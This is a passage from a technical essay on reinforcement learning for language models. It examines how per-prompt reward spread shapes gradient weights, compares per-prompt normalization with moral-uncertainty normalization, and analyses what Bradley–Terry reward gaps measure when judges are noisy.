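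Barakat and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on pass@8 for 500 steps, in five runs. On 500 held-out problems, pass@8 rose from 83.8% to 85.5%, while the success rate of a single attempt fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. They trained only about 2.6 million added parameters, which may have made it harder for the model to learn from one problem without changing how it answers others.

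### Transfer between prompts

The same mechanism can improve the policy on prompts that produce no gradient themselves. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), Prakash and Buvanesh studied a graph-search task on which all the starting model's responses earned zero reward. Training therefore stalled, and several methods designed for this problem did not help. When they added easier examples of the task, the model eventually learned to solve the original version with the same algorithm.

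Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, found the opposite with mathematics problems. They trained a model on a mix of 256 hard problems, each of which it had failed in all 128 attempts, and 256 easier ones. The model improved faster on the hard problems at first than when it trained on them alone, but its performance levelled off at a lower point.

They also trained on one hard problem paired with a single easy one. An unrelated easy problem greatly slowed learning on the hard one, while a closely related easy problem did less harm. The two easy problems had similar success rates under the starting model and, because answers earned either 0 or 1, similar reward spreads. The difference therefore came from how each easy problem was related to the hard one, not from the size of its reward spread.

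A large gradient on one prompt can therefore speed up learning on another, slow it down or barely affect it. A measure of conflict across the whole network may not show which of these happens. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) reports that the gradients for mathematics and question answering are nearly perpendicular overall but still interfere in parts of the network.

### Low-spread inputs in the GRUE experiments

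Razin and colleagues (2023) tested how much low-spread prompts improve in practice. They used the seven text-generation datasets in GRUE and two small language models, GPT-2 and T5-base. For each dataset, they trained one copy of the model with PPO and another by supervised training on reference answers. They also sampled ten responses to each of 5,000 training inputs per dataset to estimate the mean and spread of each input's reward. The reward was an automatic measure of overlap with reference texts, except on IMDB (film reviews), where a trained classifier scored sentiment.

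The datasets NarrativeQA (questions about stories), ToTTo (describing tables) and CommonGen (writing sentences from given words) contained many inputs whose rewards had a small spread and a low average. The starting model often continued the input text instead of doing the task, so all its likely responses scored about equally badly.

The table gives the average reward on the training inputs. The last two columns give the correlation between an input's initial spread and how much its average reward changed.

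| Dataset | Reward before training | After reinforcement learning | After supervised training | Correlation, reinforcement learning | Correlation, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.493 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| ToTTo | 0.024 | 0.098 | 0.305 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| CommonGen | 0.130 | 0.163 | 0.224 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| IWSLT 2017 | 0.175 | 0.239 | 0.226 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 0.227 | 0.260 | 0.279 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
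| DailyDialog | 0.191 | 0.224 | 0.189 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| IMDB | 0.831 | 0.890 | 0.880 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

On NarrativeQA, reinforcement learning did not increase the reward on average, while supervised training more than quadrupled it. On IMDB, the two methods performed about equally well and had equal correlations. Most low-spread inputs in IMDB already had high rewards, so neither method had much to improve.

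Raising the learning rate did not help the three weak datasets. On NarrativeQA, a rate ten times higher cut the final training reward from about 0.10 to 0.01. This is expected if the problem is the balance between inputs, since a higher rate does not change that balance. Sampling more varied responses did not help either.

These results do not prove that small gradients were the cause. Supervised training gives the model reference answers, but in reinforcement learning the model has to find good responses by sampling. It might fail to improve on a low-spread input because it never samples a good response.

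### Controlled experiments without sampling

To rule this out, Razin and colleagues used classification tasks with few possible labels, where they could compute each input's expected gradient exactly. They used two image datasets and one dataset of sentence pairs, each with a different network. They first trained the network to give roughly equal probability to several acceptable labels per input. They then assigned a reward of 1 to one label per input and −1 to all others. For 10% of the inputs, the label with reward 1 was not among those the network had learned, so nearly all of the network's probability was on labels with reward −1 and the reward spread was close to zero.

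After 5,000 passes through the data, reinforcement learning had not reached a high reward on these inputs, though it easily did on the other 90%. Supervised training quickly reached the maximum reward on both groups. So the small gradient is enough to slow learning on an input, even when sampling is not an obstacle.

The experiments show a large effect on what the policy learns within a fixed training budget, but they do not establish what policy training would eventually produce. The proof for the linear classifier indicates that an input with low reward spread can take extremely long to learn even without competition from other inputs, so competition from the 90% may not have caused the failures on the 10%.

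The spread in the experiment was small mainly because good responses were improbable. A reward model that compresses the scores on one prompt would instead shrink the spread by narrowing the reward gap. One variant of the experiment came closer to this by giving wrong labels on low-spread inputs a reward of 0.5 instead of −1, which cut the gap from 2 to 0.5. The network still learned poorly, but the right labels were as improbable as before, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the gap.

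### Supervised training on 1% of inputs

A short supervised phase before reinforcement learning largely solved the problem. On NarrativeQA, a full supervised phase followed by reinforcement learning gave a training reward of 0.54, compared with 0.10 for reinforcement learning alone. When Razin and colleagues cut the supervised phase to 40% of its steps and 1% of its labelled inputs, reinforcement learning still reached 96% of the reward it achieved after the full phase. The paper reports that such small amounts are enough for only some of the datasets.

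The brief phase greatly reduced the number of low-spread inputs across the training set, including unlabelled ones. Because the model uses the same parameters for every input, learning to attempt the task on the labelled 1% also changed its responses to the rest. Those responses began to differ in reward, so reinforcement learning could improve them. An input's initial spread can therefore be a poor guide to how much the policy will eventually learn on it.

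## What it would mean for a prompt to deserve more weight

A prompt can be important because a lot depends on the response, people send it often, the policy could do much better on it, or judges agree about which responses are better. Reward spread is a separate quantity, so a prompt can be important in any of these ways and still have a small gradient.

### Four kinds of importance

The stakes of a prompt are how much better one available response is than another for the people affected. The question about combining two medicines has high stakes, and the request for a birthday poem has low ones. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a similar measure for the situations an agent meets, which subtracts the expected future reward of the worst available action from that of the best. In *Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a teacher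 program that can give only a limited number of hints saves them for situations above a set level of importance.

A learner may not need help even when the stakes are high. In a simplified version of Pac-Man, the measure in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* picked out positions right next to food, because eating it is much better than moving away. A player in that position hardly needs advice. The measure also counts the best and worst actions in full, however unlikely they are. Reward spread depends on those probabilities, so a prompt can have high stakes and almost no spread.

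Prompt sampling, the outer average in the training objective, should reflect how often people send a prompt. If users ask one question 100 times as often as another, the first should come up about 100 times as often in training. Raising its rewards as well would count its frequency twice.

A prompt's room for improvement is the best expected reward the policy could reach on it minus the expected reward the policy gets now. The difference depends on responses the policy may not yet give.

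Agreement among judges is how consistently they prefer one response to another. Judges can agree when little depends on the choice, as when one of two jokes breaks off halfway, and disagree when a lot does, as when doctors are divided between two treatments.

### Four test cases

These invented rewards show how far the spread can depart from the other quantities:

| Prompt | Rewards of four sampled responses | Reward spread | Stakes | Room for improvement |
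|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent medical question, all answers good | 4.1, 4.0, 4.0, 3.9 | 0.07 | High | Small |
| Same question, all answers bad | −2.9, −3.0, −3.0, −3.1 | 0.07 | High | Large |
| Joke request, one answer garbled | 2.1, 2.0, 1.9, −6.0 | 3.46 | Low | Small |

When all the answers to the medical question are good, a small gradient is right, because it hardly matters which of them the policy gives. If updates from other prompts later make a dangerous answer more likely, the spread will grow, and so will the gradient that pushes this answer back down. But a group of samples can miss a rare dangerous answer. If the policy gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, only 1.6% of groups of 16 will contain one.

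When all the answers are bad, the spread is the same as when all are good, but the policy badly needs to change. Razin and colleagues expect this situation when a developer tries to reverse something the model already does, or when the task involves text unlike the model's original training data. The mean reward distinguishes the two cases because both concern the same question and so share an offset, but the gradient does not depend on the mean. Extra weight would not help much, because multiplying a tiny gradient by ten also multiplies its sampling noise by ten. The policy first needs some good answers to learn from, such as demonstrations written by people.

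The joke request has about 49 times the spread of the medical question, nearly all of it from one garbled joke. Without that response, the spread would be 0.08. A user who receives the garbled joke loses a few seconds. The update may still be useful, since it could make garbled text less likely on other prompts, but this benefit doesn't depend on how much the joke matters.

In the fourth case, a common question about resetting a password and a rare one about a tropical disease have equal reward spreads. Their gradients can then be equally large each time they appear, and the common question has more influence only because it appears more often. If the developer removes duplicate prompts from the training set, the common question loses that extra influence, and the reward spread does not restore it.

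### The case for following the spread

A developer who leaves the rewards unnormalized can defend the resulting weights with this argument:

1. A difference in reward measures value on one scale across all prompts.
2. The aim of training is to make the sum of value as large as possible.
3. The gradient is the right local step towards that aim.

So a prompt with a larger spread deserves more weight, other things equal.

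Let $v(x,y)$ be the real value of response $y$ to prompt $x$. Under the first premise, $r(x,y)=k\,v(x,y)+b(x)$, where $k$ is positive and the same for every prompt, and the offset $b(x)$ can vary between prompts. The offset does not affect the gradient, so the direction that raises average reward fastest also raises average value fastest.

Now suppose that each prompt $i$ has its own parameters and that the developer can afford only a small total change, of length $\varepsilon$. A change $\Delta_i$ to prompt $i$'s parameters raises its expected reward by about $g_i\cdot\Delta_i$, where $g_i$ is the prompt's gradient. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of these gains is largest when

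$$\Delta_i=\varepsilon\,\frac{g_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j\|g_j\|^2}}$$

Each prompt's parameters should therefore move in proportion to its gradient. If prompt A's gradient is 7.5 times B's, A's parameters should move 7.5 times as far, and A's gain will be about 56 times B's. Moving both prompts' parameters equally far would produce less total value.

For reward models trained on comparisons, the first premise is the most doubtful, because a wide gap may show how reliably people prefer one response to another, not how much better it is. The best reply is that the scale only needs to be roughly right. If people find large differences in value easier to see than small ones, reward gaps will still tend to be wider where responses differ more in value. The garbled joke is an exception.

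The second premise implies that a gain on one prompt fully makes up for an equal loss on another. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) lists several other ways to combine interests when two parties bargain over a joint policy. The egalitarian rule maximizes the smaller of the two parties' gains over what they would get without a deal, and the Nash rule maximizes the product of those gains.

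Applying the Nash rule to prompts gives very different weights. Let $m_0(x)$ be the mean reward on a prompt before training. Once every prompt has improved a little, the gradient of the logarithm of the product is

$$\sum_x\frac{g(x)}{m(x)-m_0(x)}$$

Doubling all the rewards on one prompt doubles both its gradient and its gain, so its contribution stays the same. Wider reward gaps would not lead a developer with this aim to give a prompt more weight.

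The best reply is that different prompts can come from the same person. Someone may ask for both a poem and medical advice, and adding up the value of the answers measures how much that person benefits overall. The developer can also count severe harm more heavily in $v$ itself. The reply is weaker when different groups of people send different prompts, since a gain for one group does not compensate another.

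### A steep slope and a large gain

One objection to the third premise is that a steep local slope need not lead to a large gain. In the two-response example, the gradient is $D\,p(1-p)$, which is the room for improvement, $D(1-p)$, multiplied by $p$. When the reward gap $D$ is 1, prompts with $p=0.1$ and $p=0.9$ both have a spread of 0.3 and a gradient of 0.09, but the first can still gain 0.9 and the second only 0.1.

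The difference appears after a single large step. Raising the logit by 1 takes the first prompt from 0.10 to 0.23 and the second from 0.90 to 0.96. The first prompt's slope doubles to 0.18, while the second's falls to 0.04.

Dividing each gradient by $p$ would make it equal to the room for improvement. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) shows that this amounts to maximizing the average of $\ln p$ instead of $p$, so it changes the objective as well as the weights. In *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026) tested this and other weightings that favour hard prompts. They found that this one helped models that started with almost no successes but not models that had already had supervised training.

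Ge and colleagues raise a separate difficulty, which is that a long step can overshoot where the slope changes quickly. The rate at which the slope changes is called the curvature, and a standard safe step size is one divided by the largest curvature nearby. For questions with one right answer, they prove that the curvature of a prompt's expected reward near the current parameters is at most a constant times the prompt's reward spread. Dividing each prompt's gradient by its spread therefore gives that prompt a suitable step size. If the prompts' gradients are perpendicular, this gives a better guarantee of convergence whenever the spread, averaged over prompts and training steps, is below 0.4.

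Curvature matters for learned rewards too, because multiplying a prompt's rewards by $k$ multiplies both its gradient and its curvature by $k$. A prompt with its own parameters would then need a step size $k$ times smaller, so its best step would stay the same length. This undermines the calculation for A and B, which capped the total movement and ignored curvature.

The best reply is that training takes many small steps and computes a new gradient at each one. Once a prompt has little left to gain, its gradient soon shrinks, and its weight shrinks too. A small enough step along the full gradient also never lowers the sum, whereas Barakat and colleagues showed that a step with other weights can. But this reply justifies only each step by itself, not the whole sequence of steps. Heckel and colleagues calculated which weights bring a prompt to a target success rate fastest. When successes are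 rare and sampling responses takes most of the compute, these weights favour prompts with low success rates.

### Equal say for incomparable scales

If rewards on different prompts have no common scale, adding them up weights the prompts arbitrarily, and the developer needs another rule. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) describes the same problem in voting and the division of goods, where an unnormalized sum favours whoever reports the largest numbers. Normalizing by letting each voter spread a total of 1 over the alternatives is like giving everyone one vote.

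Philosophers face a similar problem with moral theories. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2020) considers a person who is unsure which theory is right. The person assigns each theory a credence, or probability of being true. Each theory gives every option a degree of choice-worthiness, which is the strength of the reasons for choosing it. The person wants to pick the option with the highest expected choice-worthiness, but each theory's unit of choice-worthiness is arbitrary. Under the paper's principle of equal say, theories with equal credence should have equal influence over the decision.

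One way to make this exact starts from a theory that rates all options the same. Such a theory cannot affect the decision, so a theory's say can be its distance from the nearest uniform theory. If a theory gives $n$ options the values $a_1,\dots,a_n$, these are the coordinates of a point. The nearest uniform theory gives every option the mean value $\bar a$, and the distance to it is

$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-\bar a)^2}=\sqrt{n}\,\sigma$$

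where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the values. For a fixed set of options, equal say therefore means equal variance. This result depends on using ordinary straight-line distance. Adding up the absolute differences leads to equal average deviation from the median, and using only the largest difference leads to equal ranges. MacAskill and colleagues concede that straight-line distance is not obviously correct.

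Their other argument uses voting power. Suppose the person adds a tiny credence $q$ to a theory $T$ without knowing how the rest is divided. The chance that this reverses the order of two options is proportional to $q$ times the difference between their values under $T$. If it does, the improvement according to $T$ equals that difference. The expected benefit for the pair is the chance times the improvement, so it is proportional to the squared difference. Averaged over all pairs of options, the squared difference is twice the variance of the options' values under $T$, so theories get equal expected benefit only if their variances are equal.

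The proof assumes, among other things, that the person knows nothing that distinguishes one option from another. If equal say meant only an equal chance of changing the decision, the result would instead be an equal average absolute difference between options.

MacAskill and colleagues favour variance because both arguments support it in the form they find most natural. They reject equal ranges because these would give too much influence to a theory that sorts options into only two classes. Under equal ranges, someone with a 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying could be forbidden to lie to a murderer to save their family.

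Others have reached different conclusions. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) derives equal ranges for people whose preferences follow expected utility. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) objects that equal variance can leave one party to a compromise expecting a loss. Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that equal variance can do worse over a series of choices by the standards of every theory the person finds possible. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an essay by a collaborator of the three philosophers, says their joint search for a principled method failed "in a certain sense".

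### Where the analogy with prompts holds and fails

Per-prompt normalization also makes variances equal. The reasoning for equal influence fits best when several reward functions score the same responses. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) divide each function's scores by their own spread before adding them. If two unrelated rewards have spreads of 1 and 5, their correlations with standard GRPO's advantage are 0.20 and 0.98. With separate normalization, both are 0.71. In one experiment, they trained a model to translate English into readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Standard GRPO favoured readability so much that the model stopped using Japanese characters, which did not happen with separate normalization.

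These reward functions score the same responses, whereas each prompt has its own. Prompts compete only through shared parameters, so the options they have in common are the policies that training could produce. For prompts to have equal say, their expected rewards would need equal variance across those policies, but GRPO uses the spread across responses from one policy. In the two-response case with a gap of 1, changing $p$ can move the expected reward across a range of 1, whatever the current value of $p$. The spread does depend on that value, falling from 0.5 at $p=0.5$ to about 0.1 at $p=0.01$.

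The spread also changes as the policy learns. MacAskill and colleagues avoid such shifts by fixing the probabilities of the options in advance.

The analogy can also treat the reward model as one moral theory and each prompt as a separate decision. The philosophers' argument then counts against per-prompt normalization. They call a method narrow if it rescales theories within each decision and broad if it sets one scale for each theory across all decisions. They prefer broad methods, mainly because narrow ones cannot allow some decisions to have higher stakes than others. For example, whether to tell a lie may matter little to a utilitarian but a great deal to a Kantian.

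Narrow methods can also recommend A over B, B over C and C over A in three separate decisions. This problem arises only with several theories. With a single reward model, dividing by a positive number never changes the order of the responses.

Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) took the broad approach in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, training one agent on 57 Atari games whose scores differ greatly in size. They used one scale per game, so moments with a lot to gain kept their extra weight within each game. When the agent trained on the original scores, this scaling raised its median result from 0.3% to 107% of human performance. It was reasonable to give every game equal importance, but a developer may not want to do the same for every prompt.

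*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) likewise uses a single variance for each moral theory, averaged over the situations an agent can meet. Its experiments also show a weakness of equal variance. An agent can divert a runaway trolley from several people towards one person. Utilitarianism favours diverting it, while a theory that counts only harm the agent causes favours doing nothing. Adding a "doomsday" option, which both theories rate worst, often changes the agent's choice to doing nothing. If this is the only decision, five people are on the track and the theories have equal credence, the two original options tie without doomsday. With it, the preference for doing nothing counts nearly eight times as much as the preference for diverting, because doomsday widens utilitarianism's scale far more than the other theory's.

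A garbled joke has a similar effect under per-prompt normalization. It widens the spread of rewards, so dividing by that spread leaves only small differences between the other jokes' rewards. Without normalization, those differences keep their size, but the garbled joke gives the whole prompt a larger gradient.

MacAskill and colleagues also mention the objection that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. Likewise, one cannot be unfair to a prompt. Fairness to the people who send prompts would not require weighting each prompt equally either, since some people send many more than others.

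Dividing all of a reward model's outputs by one number keeps the differences between prompts' spreads. Those differences reflect the prompts' stakes only if the reward model measures value on the same scale for every prompt. If it doesn't, dividing each prompt's rewards by their own spread removes an arbitrary difference in weight, but the new weights are no better matched to the stakes.

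## What a Bradley–Terry reward difference measures

The case for leaving rewards unnormalized depends on one point of reward representing the same amount of value on every prompt. For a reward model trained on comparisons, that holds only if people's choices are equally noisy on every prompt.

### A reward gap is a log-odds

Take two responses to one prompt and suppose that a share $q$ of judges prefers the first. If $d$ is the first response's reward minus the second's, the average Bradley–Terry loss is

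$$L(d)=-q\,\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}-(1-q)\,\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{d}}$$

The slope of this loss is the predicted probability $1/(1+e^{-d})$ minus $q$. It is zero when the prediction equals the share of judges, which gives

$$d=\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

The best-fitting reward gap between two responses is the log-odds of people's choices between them. The preference-learning theory paper *Mind the Gap* (2026) gives the same formula. An even split produces a gap of 0, a 60% majority 0.41, a 95% majority 2.94 and a 99% majority 4.60.

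With more than two responses, the reward gap between A and C must also equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. If 73% of judges prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, the model must predict that 88% prefer A to C. If real choices don't fit this pattern, the fitted gaps are a compromise between them. *Mind the Gap* points out that no single score can represent cyclic preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

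The reward gap also depends on how the developer records disagreement. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Bradley–Terry models on data in which several people had judged each pair. Some models were trained on the share of votes for each response, and others on only the majority's choice, which turns a 60–40 split into a unanimous label. The models trained on vote shares had smaller reward gaps, as the formula predicts.

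### Value divided by noise

A simple model of judges connects these log-odds to value. Suppose a judge's impression of a response is its real value $v(x,y)$ plus a random error:

$$u(x,y)=v(x,y)+\eta(x)\,\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a separate draw for each response from the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. The noise scale $\eta(x)$ sets how large the errors are on prompt $x$, in units of value. The judge picks the response with the higher $u$. The difference between two Gumbel draws follows a logistic curve, so

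$$P(y_1\text{ preferred to }y_2\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(v(x,y_1)-v(x,y_2))/\eta(x)}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with $r(x,y)=v(x,y)/\eta(x)+b(x)$, where $b(x)$ is the prompt's offset. If $s_v(x)$ is the standard deviation of real value over the policy's responses, the learned reward spread is

$$s(x)=\frac{s_v(x)}{\eta(x)}$$

Dividing the reward by $\eta$ also divides the prompt's gradient by $\eta$. A policy trained on these rewards therefore maximizes the average of $v/\eta$ instead of the average of $v$, and prompts on which judges choose more randomly have less influence on the policy.

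We cannot tell from choice data how much of a small gap comes from noise, even if we collect more comparisons of the same kind. Doubling both the differences in value and the noise scale on a prompt leaves every choice probability the same. Fang and colleagues prove a version of this for a related model with normally distributed errors, using one multiplier for all prompts. Because each comparison involves two responses to the same prompt, the argument also works with a different multiplier for each prompt.

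The problem is familiar in discrete-choice statistics, which studies how people choose between options such as driving and taking the bus. Following Train's 2009 textbook, SAS's software manual *The BCHOICE Procedure* explains that the estimated coefficients describe the effect of each observed factor relative to the standard deviation of the unobserved ones. Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* adds that this scale exists even though the data do not identify it. Analysts usually set it to 1 by convention, and the Bradley–Terry model does the same for every prompt.

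Suppose an extra minute of travel lowers the log-odds of taking the bus by 0.10 among commuters and by 0.05 among tourists. The tourists may care half as much about time, or they may care equally but choose twice as randomly. Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, conclude that such a difference can reflect preferences, error variance or both, and that more flexible models of the same choices cannot separate the two.

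They are more hopeful about studies that tie the scale to a measurable characteristic of the person or the choice, including Swait and Louviere's 1993 work. But that characteristic may affect preferences as well as noise. A developer who let the noise scale depend on a prompt's topic would face this problem, because both preferences and noise could differ between medical and formatting prompts.

The noise scale cancels in some ratios. For example, dividing the coefficient on time by the coefficient on price gives the amount a traveller would pay to save a minute. The scale also cancels in ratios of reward gaps within one prompt, so if the reward gap between A and B is twice the gap between B and C, the same is true of their real values. Gaps on different prompts have no shared attribute like price to divide by, so comparisons between them can still depend on the noise scale of each prompt.

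### A formatting question and a dosage question

Suppose that on a formatting question, 95% of judges prefer a response with a clean table to one with a broken table. On a second prompt, a user asks how much of a drug to take. One response gives the right dose and the other a harmful one, but both sound plausible, and only 60% of judges without medical training prefer the right one. Suppose also that the policy gives each response half the time on both prompts and both prompts have the same sensitivity.

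| | Formatting question | Dosage question |
|---|---|---|
| Judges who prefer the better response | 95% | 60% |
| Reward gap | 2.94 | 0.41 |
| Reward spread | 1.47 | 0.20 |
| Gradient on the logit | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Share of total gradient magnitude | 88% | 12% |

About seven dosage questions would together match the gradient of one formatting question. If the two prompts pulled a shared parameter in opposite directions, the policy would get better at formatting tables and worse at giving correct doses.

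If pharmacists judge the dosage question instead and 99% of them choose the right dose, the gap rises to 4.60 and the question's share of the total gradient magnitude rises from 12% to 61%, although the right dose matters no more to the patient than before. Noise can outweigh even a large difference in value. Under the same model of judges, if the right dose is worth 100 times as much as the clean table, the lay judges' noise scale must be about 726 times as large on the dosage question as on the formatting question.

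A log-odds does not measure how uncertain we are about which response is better. If 1,000 lay judges split 600 to 400, the majority is very unlikely to be due to chance, yet the best-fitting gap is 0.41, the same as if five judges split three to two. So the smaller weight can't be justified as a cautious way to learn less from prompts where the better response is uncertain.

Real formatting questions are often less clear-cut than a broken table. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined samples of response pairs on which annotators disagreed in the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 datasets. Format contributed to the disagreement in 20% of the MultiPref sample and 32% of the HelpSteer2 one. The paper attributes most disagreement to differences in taste or to unclear prompts, and relatively little to mistakes.

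The same formula fits a split between people with firm but opposite tastes, though "noise" is then a poor name for it. Suppose 60% of users gain 1 unit of value from a short answer and 40% lose 10 units because it leaves out something they need. Each user chooses consistently. The reward gap is 0.41 in favour of the short answer, but switching to it lowers the value users get by 3.4 units on average, so the gap has the wrong sign as well as the wrong size.

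### When every judge agrees

If every judge prefers the same response, $q=1$ and the log-odds is infinite. The loss becomes $\ln(1+e^{-d})$, which keeps falling as the gap $d$ grows. No finite gap minimizes this loss, so something other than the fit to these choices must keep a trained model's gap finite.

One such thing is when training stops. If the gap $d$ is a free parameter that starts at 0 and follows the gradient in small steps, then after time $t$ (the number of steps times the learning rate) it satisfies

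$$d+e^{d}=1+t$$

The gap is 2.2 at $t=10$, 4.6 at $t=100$ and 6.9 at $t=1000$. Once the gap is large, each tenfold increase in training time adds about 2.3 points, whether the labels concern a spelling mistake or a drug dose.

Regularization can also determine the size of the gap. Adding a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}d^2$ to the loss gives a best gap of about 3.4 when $\lambda=0.01$ and 5.2 when $\lambda=0.001$. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) uses a different penalty, which keeps the model's distribution over preference probabilities close to a chosen starting distribution, and proves that the best fit is then finite. The gap's size therefore depends partly on the developer's choice of penalty.

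Model capacity matters because the labels for any one pair of responses are usually unanimous. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) notes that real datasets typically contain only one comparison of any two responses to a prompt. A network can still learn log-odds by treating similar pairs alike. If 95 of 100 formatting comparisons favour the clean table, a network that cannot tell the comparisons apart fits a gap of 2.94 to all of them, but one with enough capacity to memorize each comparison can push all 100 gaps towards infinity, including the five in the wrong direction.

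Near-unanimous labels are nearly as hard to use. Raising the share of judges who prefer one response from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 to the reward gap, while raising it from 98% to 99% adds 0.70. A small error in estimating a probability near 0 or 1 therefore becomes a large error in reward. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) derives an error bound that grows as the probability approaches 0 or 1, and advises comparing responses that are fairly close in reward.

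When nearly everyone prefers the same response, their choices also don't show how much better it is. Whitfill and Slocum compare fixing an obvious spelling error with replacing dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would choose the better response in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally important. Bierlaire's note describes the limiting case, in which the noise goes to zero and people always choose the better option, however small its advantage.

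### Whether higher stakes make choices more consistent

The strongest reply is that people choose more consistently when more is at stake. A judge may pick almost at random between two birthday poems because the choice hardly matters to them, but think carefully before choosing between two medical answers. Reward gaps would then tend to be larger on important prompts, and it would be appropriate for the unnormalized gradient to give those prompts more weight.

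Let $D_v$ be the difference in value between two responses. If the noise scale is proportional to $D_v^{\,a}$ for some number $a$, the reward gap is proportional to $D_v^{\,1-a}$. Suppose one prompt has 100 times the stakes of another:

| How noise changes with stakes | Ratio of the two reward gaps |
|---|---|
| Falls as stakes rise ($a=-0.5$) | 1,000 |
| Constant ($a=0$) | 100 |
| Rises with the square root of stakes ($a=0.5$) | 10 |
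| Rises in proportion to stakes ($a=1$) | 1 |
| Rises faster than stakes ($a=1.5$) | 0.1 |

Reward differences give prompts the right weights only if the judges' noise is the same on every prompt. If judges take more care on important prompts, the order of the prompts is preserved but the important ones get too much weight. If noise rises with the stakes but more slowly, the order is still preserved but the differences between prompts shrink. If noise rises faster than the stakes, as it does for the lay judges in the dosage example, the order reverses.

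The reply holds as long as the noise scale is unrelated to the stakes, even if it varies between prompts. Among prompts with a given value difference $D_v$, the average reward gap is then $D_v$ times the average of $1/\eta$, and that average is the same at every level of stakes. The unnormalized weighting would therefore be about right for large groups of prompts, though wrong for individual ones, provided that the labels are not so one-sided that training time or regularization sets the gaps.

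Noise and stakes may be related for two reasons. Questions about medicine, law or money often require knowledge that most annotators lack and can't make up for by being careful. Zhang and colleagues note that annotators can struggle to detect errors. Annotators also don't bear the consequences of their choices. Someone paid to compare hundreds of responses has no more at stake when one of them concerns a drug, so evidence that people choose carefully for themselves may not apply to annotators.

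The nearest evidence comes from Whitfill and Slocum, who asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with a better one, for more than 25,000 pairs. They trained one model on these amounts and another on choices alone, then tested how well each model's implied reward differences predicted the amounts for new pairs. The model trained on amounts had a 56% lower mean squared error, which suggests that Bradley–Terry rewards capture strength of preference poorly. But squared error also rises when scores are in different units, so testing whether the two models ranked the pairs differently would be more informative. The comparison also does not show whether choices were more consistent on prompts with higher stakes.

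### Labels for how much better a response is

Another possible remedy is to ask annotators how much better the preferred response is. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at Nvidia did this in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024). Usually, three to five annotators judged each pair. They called one response "slightly better", "better" or "much better", which the researchers coded as a strength $m$ of 1, 2 or 3. Annotators could also reject both responses, but they could not declare a tie.

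The researchers compared the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss with two losses that use the strength. If $d$ is now the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's, the two losses are

$$L_{\text{margin}}=-\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-(d-m)}}\qquad\qquad L_{\text{scaled}}=-m\,\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

The margin loss, which Meta's researchers had introduced earlier, increases the gap directly. If 95% of similar comparisons favour one response and all carry the same strength label, the gap that minimises the loss is 3.9 for "slightly better" and 5.9 for "much better", compared with 2.94 without a margin. The loss therefore adds information about strength, but it assumes that one step on the verbal scale equals one unit of log-odds on every prompt.

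The scaled loss works differently. Wang and colleagues liken it to showing the network a pair more often when the preference is stronger. If all the labels on a pair have the same strength, $m$ multiplies the whole loss and the best gap stays at the ordinary log-odds. The gap changes only when the two sides differ in strength. For instance, if 60% of judges call the right dose "much better" and 40% call the wrong one "slightly better", the best gap is

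$$\ln\frac{0.6\times 3}{0.4\times 1}=1.50$$

instead of 0.41. With unanimous labels the best gap is still infinite, although a strength of 3 makes it grow faster. After equal training, it ends up about 1.1 points larger than with a strength of 1.

In the released data, however, each pair has a single combined label. The researchers averaged the three most similar judgements and rounded the result. They dropped the 10% of pairs on which even these three judgements were far apart, and the 22% whose average rounded to zero. If three of five judges say "slightly better" and two say "slightly worse", the three most similar judgements all agree, so the label doesn't reflect the dissent. If there are only three judges and two say "slightly better" while one says "slightly worse", the average rounds to zero and the pair is dropped. The 60–40 dosage question could therefore enter the data as a unanimous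 preference or not at all.

This filtering raised a standard measure of agreement, on which 1 is perfect, from 0.489 to 0.878. The first figure measures how well annotators agreed on both direction and strength when they judged independently, and it suggests that a single strength label is fairly noisy.

On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score, the model trained with the scaled loss scored 92.7, while those trained with the ordinary and margin losses both scored 91.5. Strength labels therefore helped the model identify better responses. But the test compares only responses to the same prompt, so multiplying all the rewards on any one prompt by 10 would not change the result.

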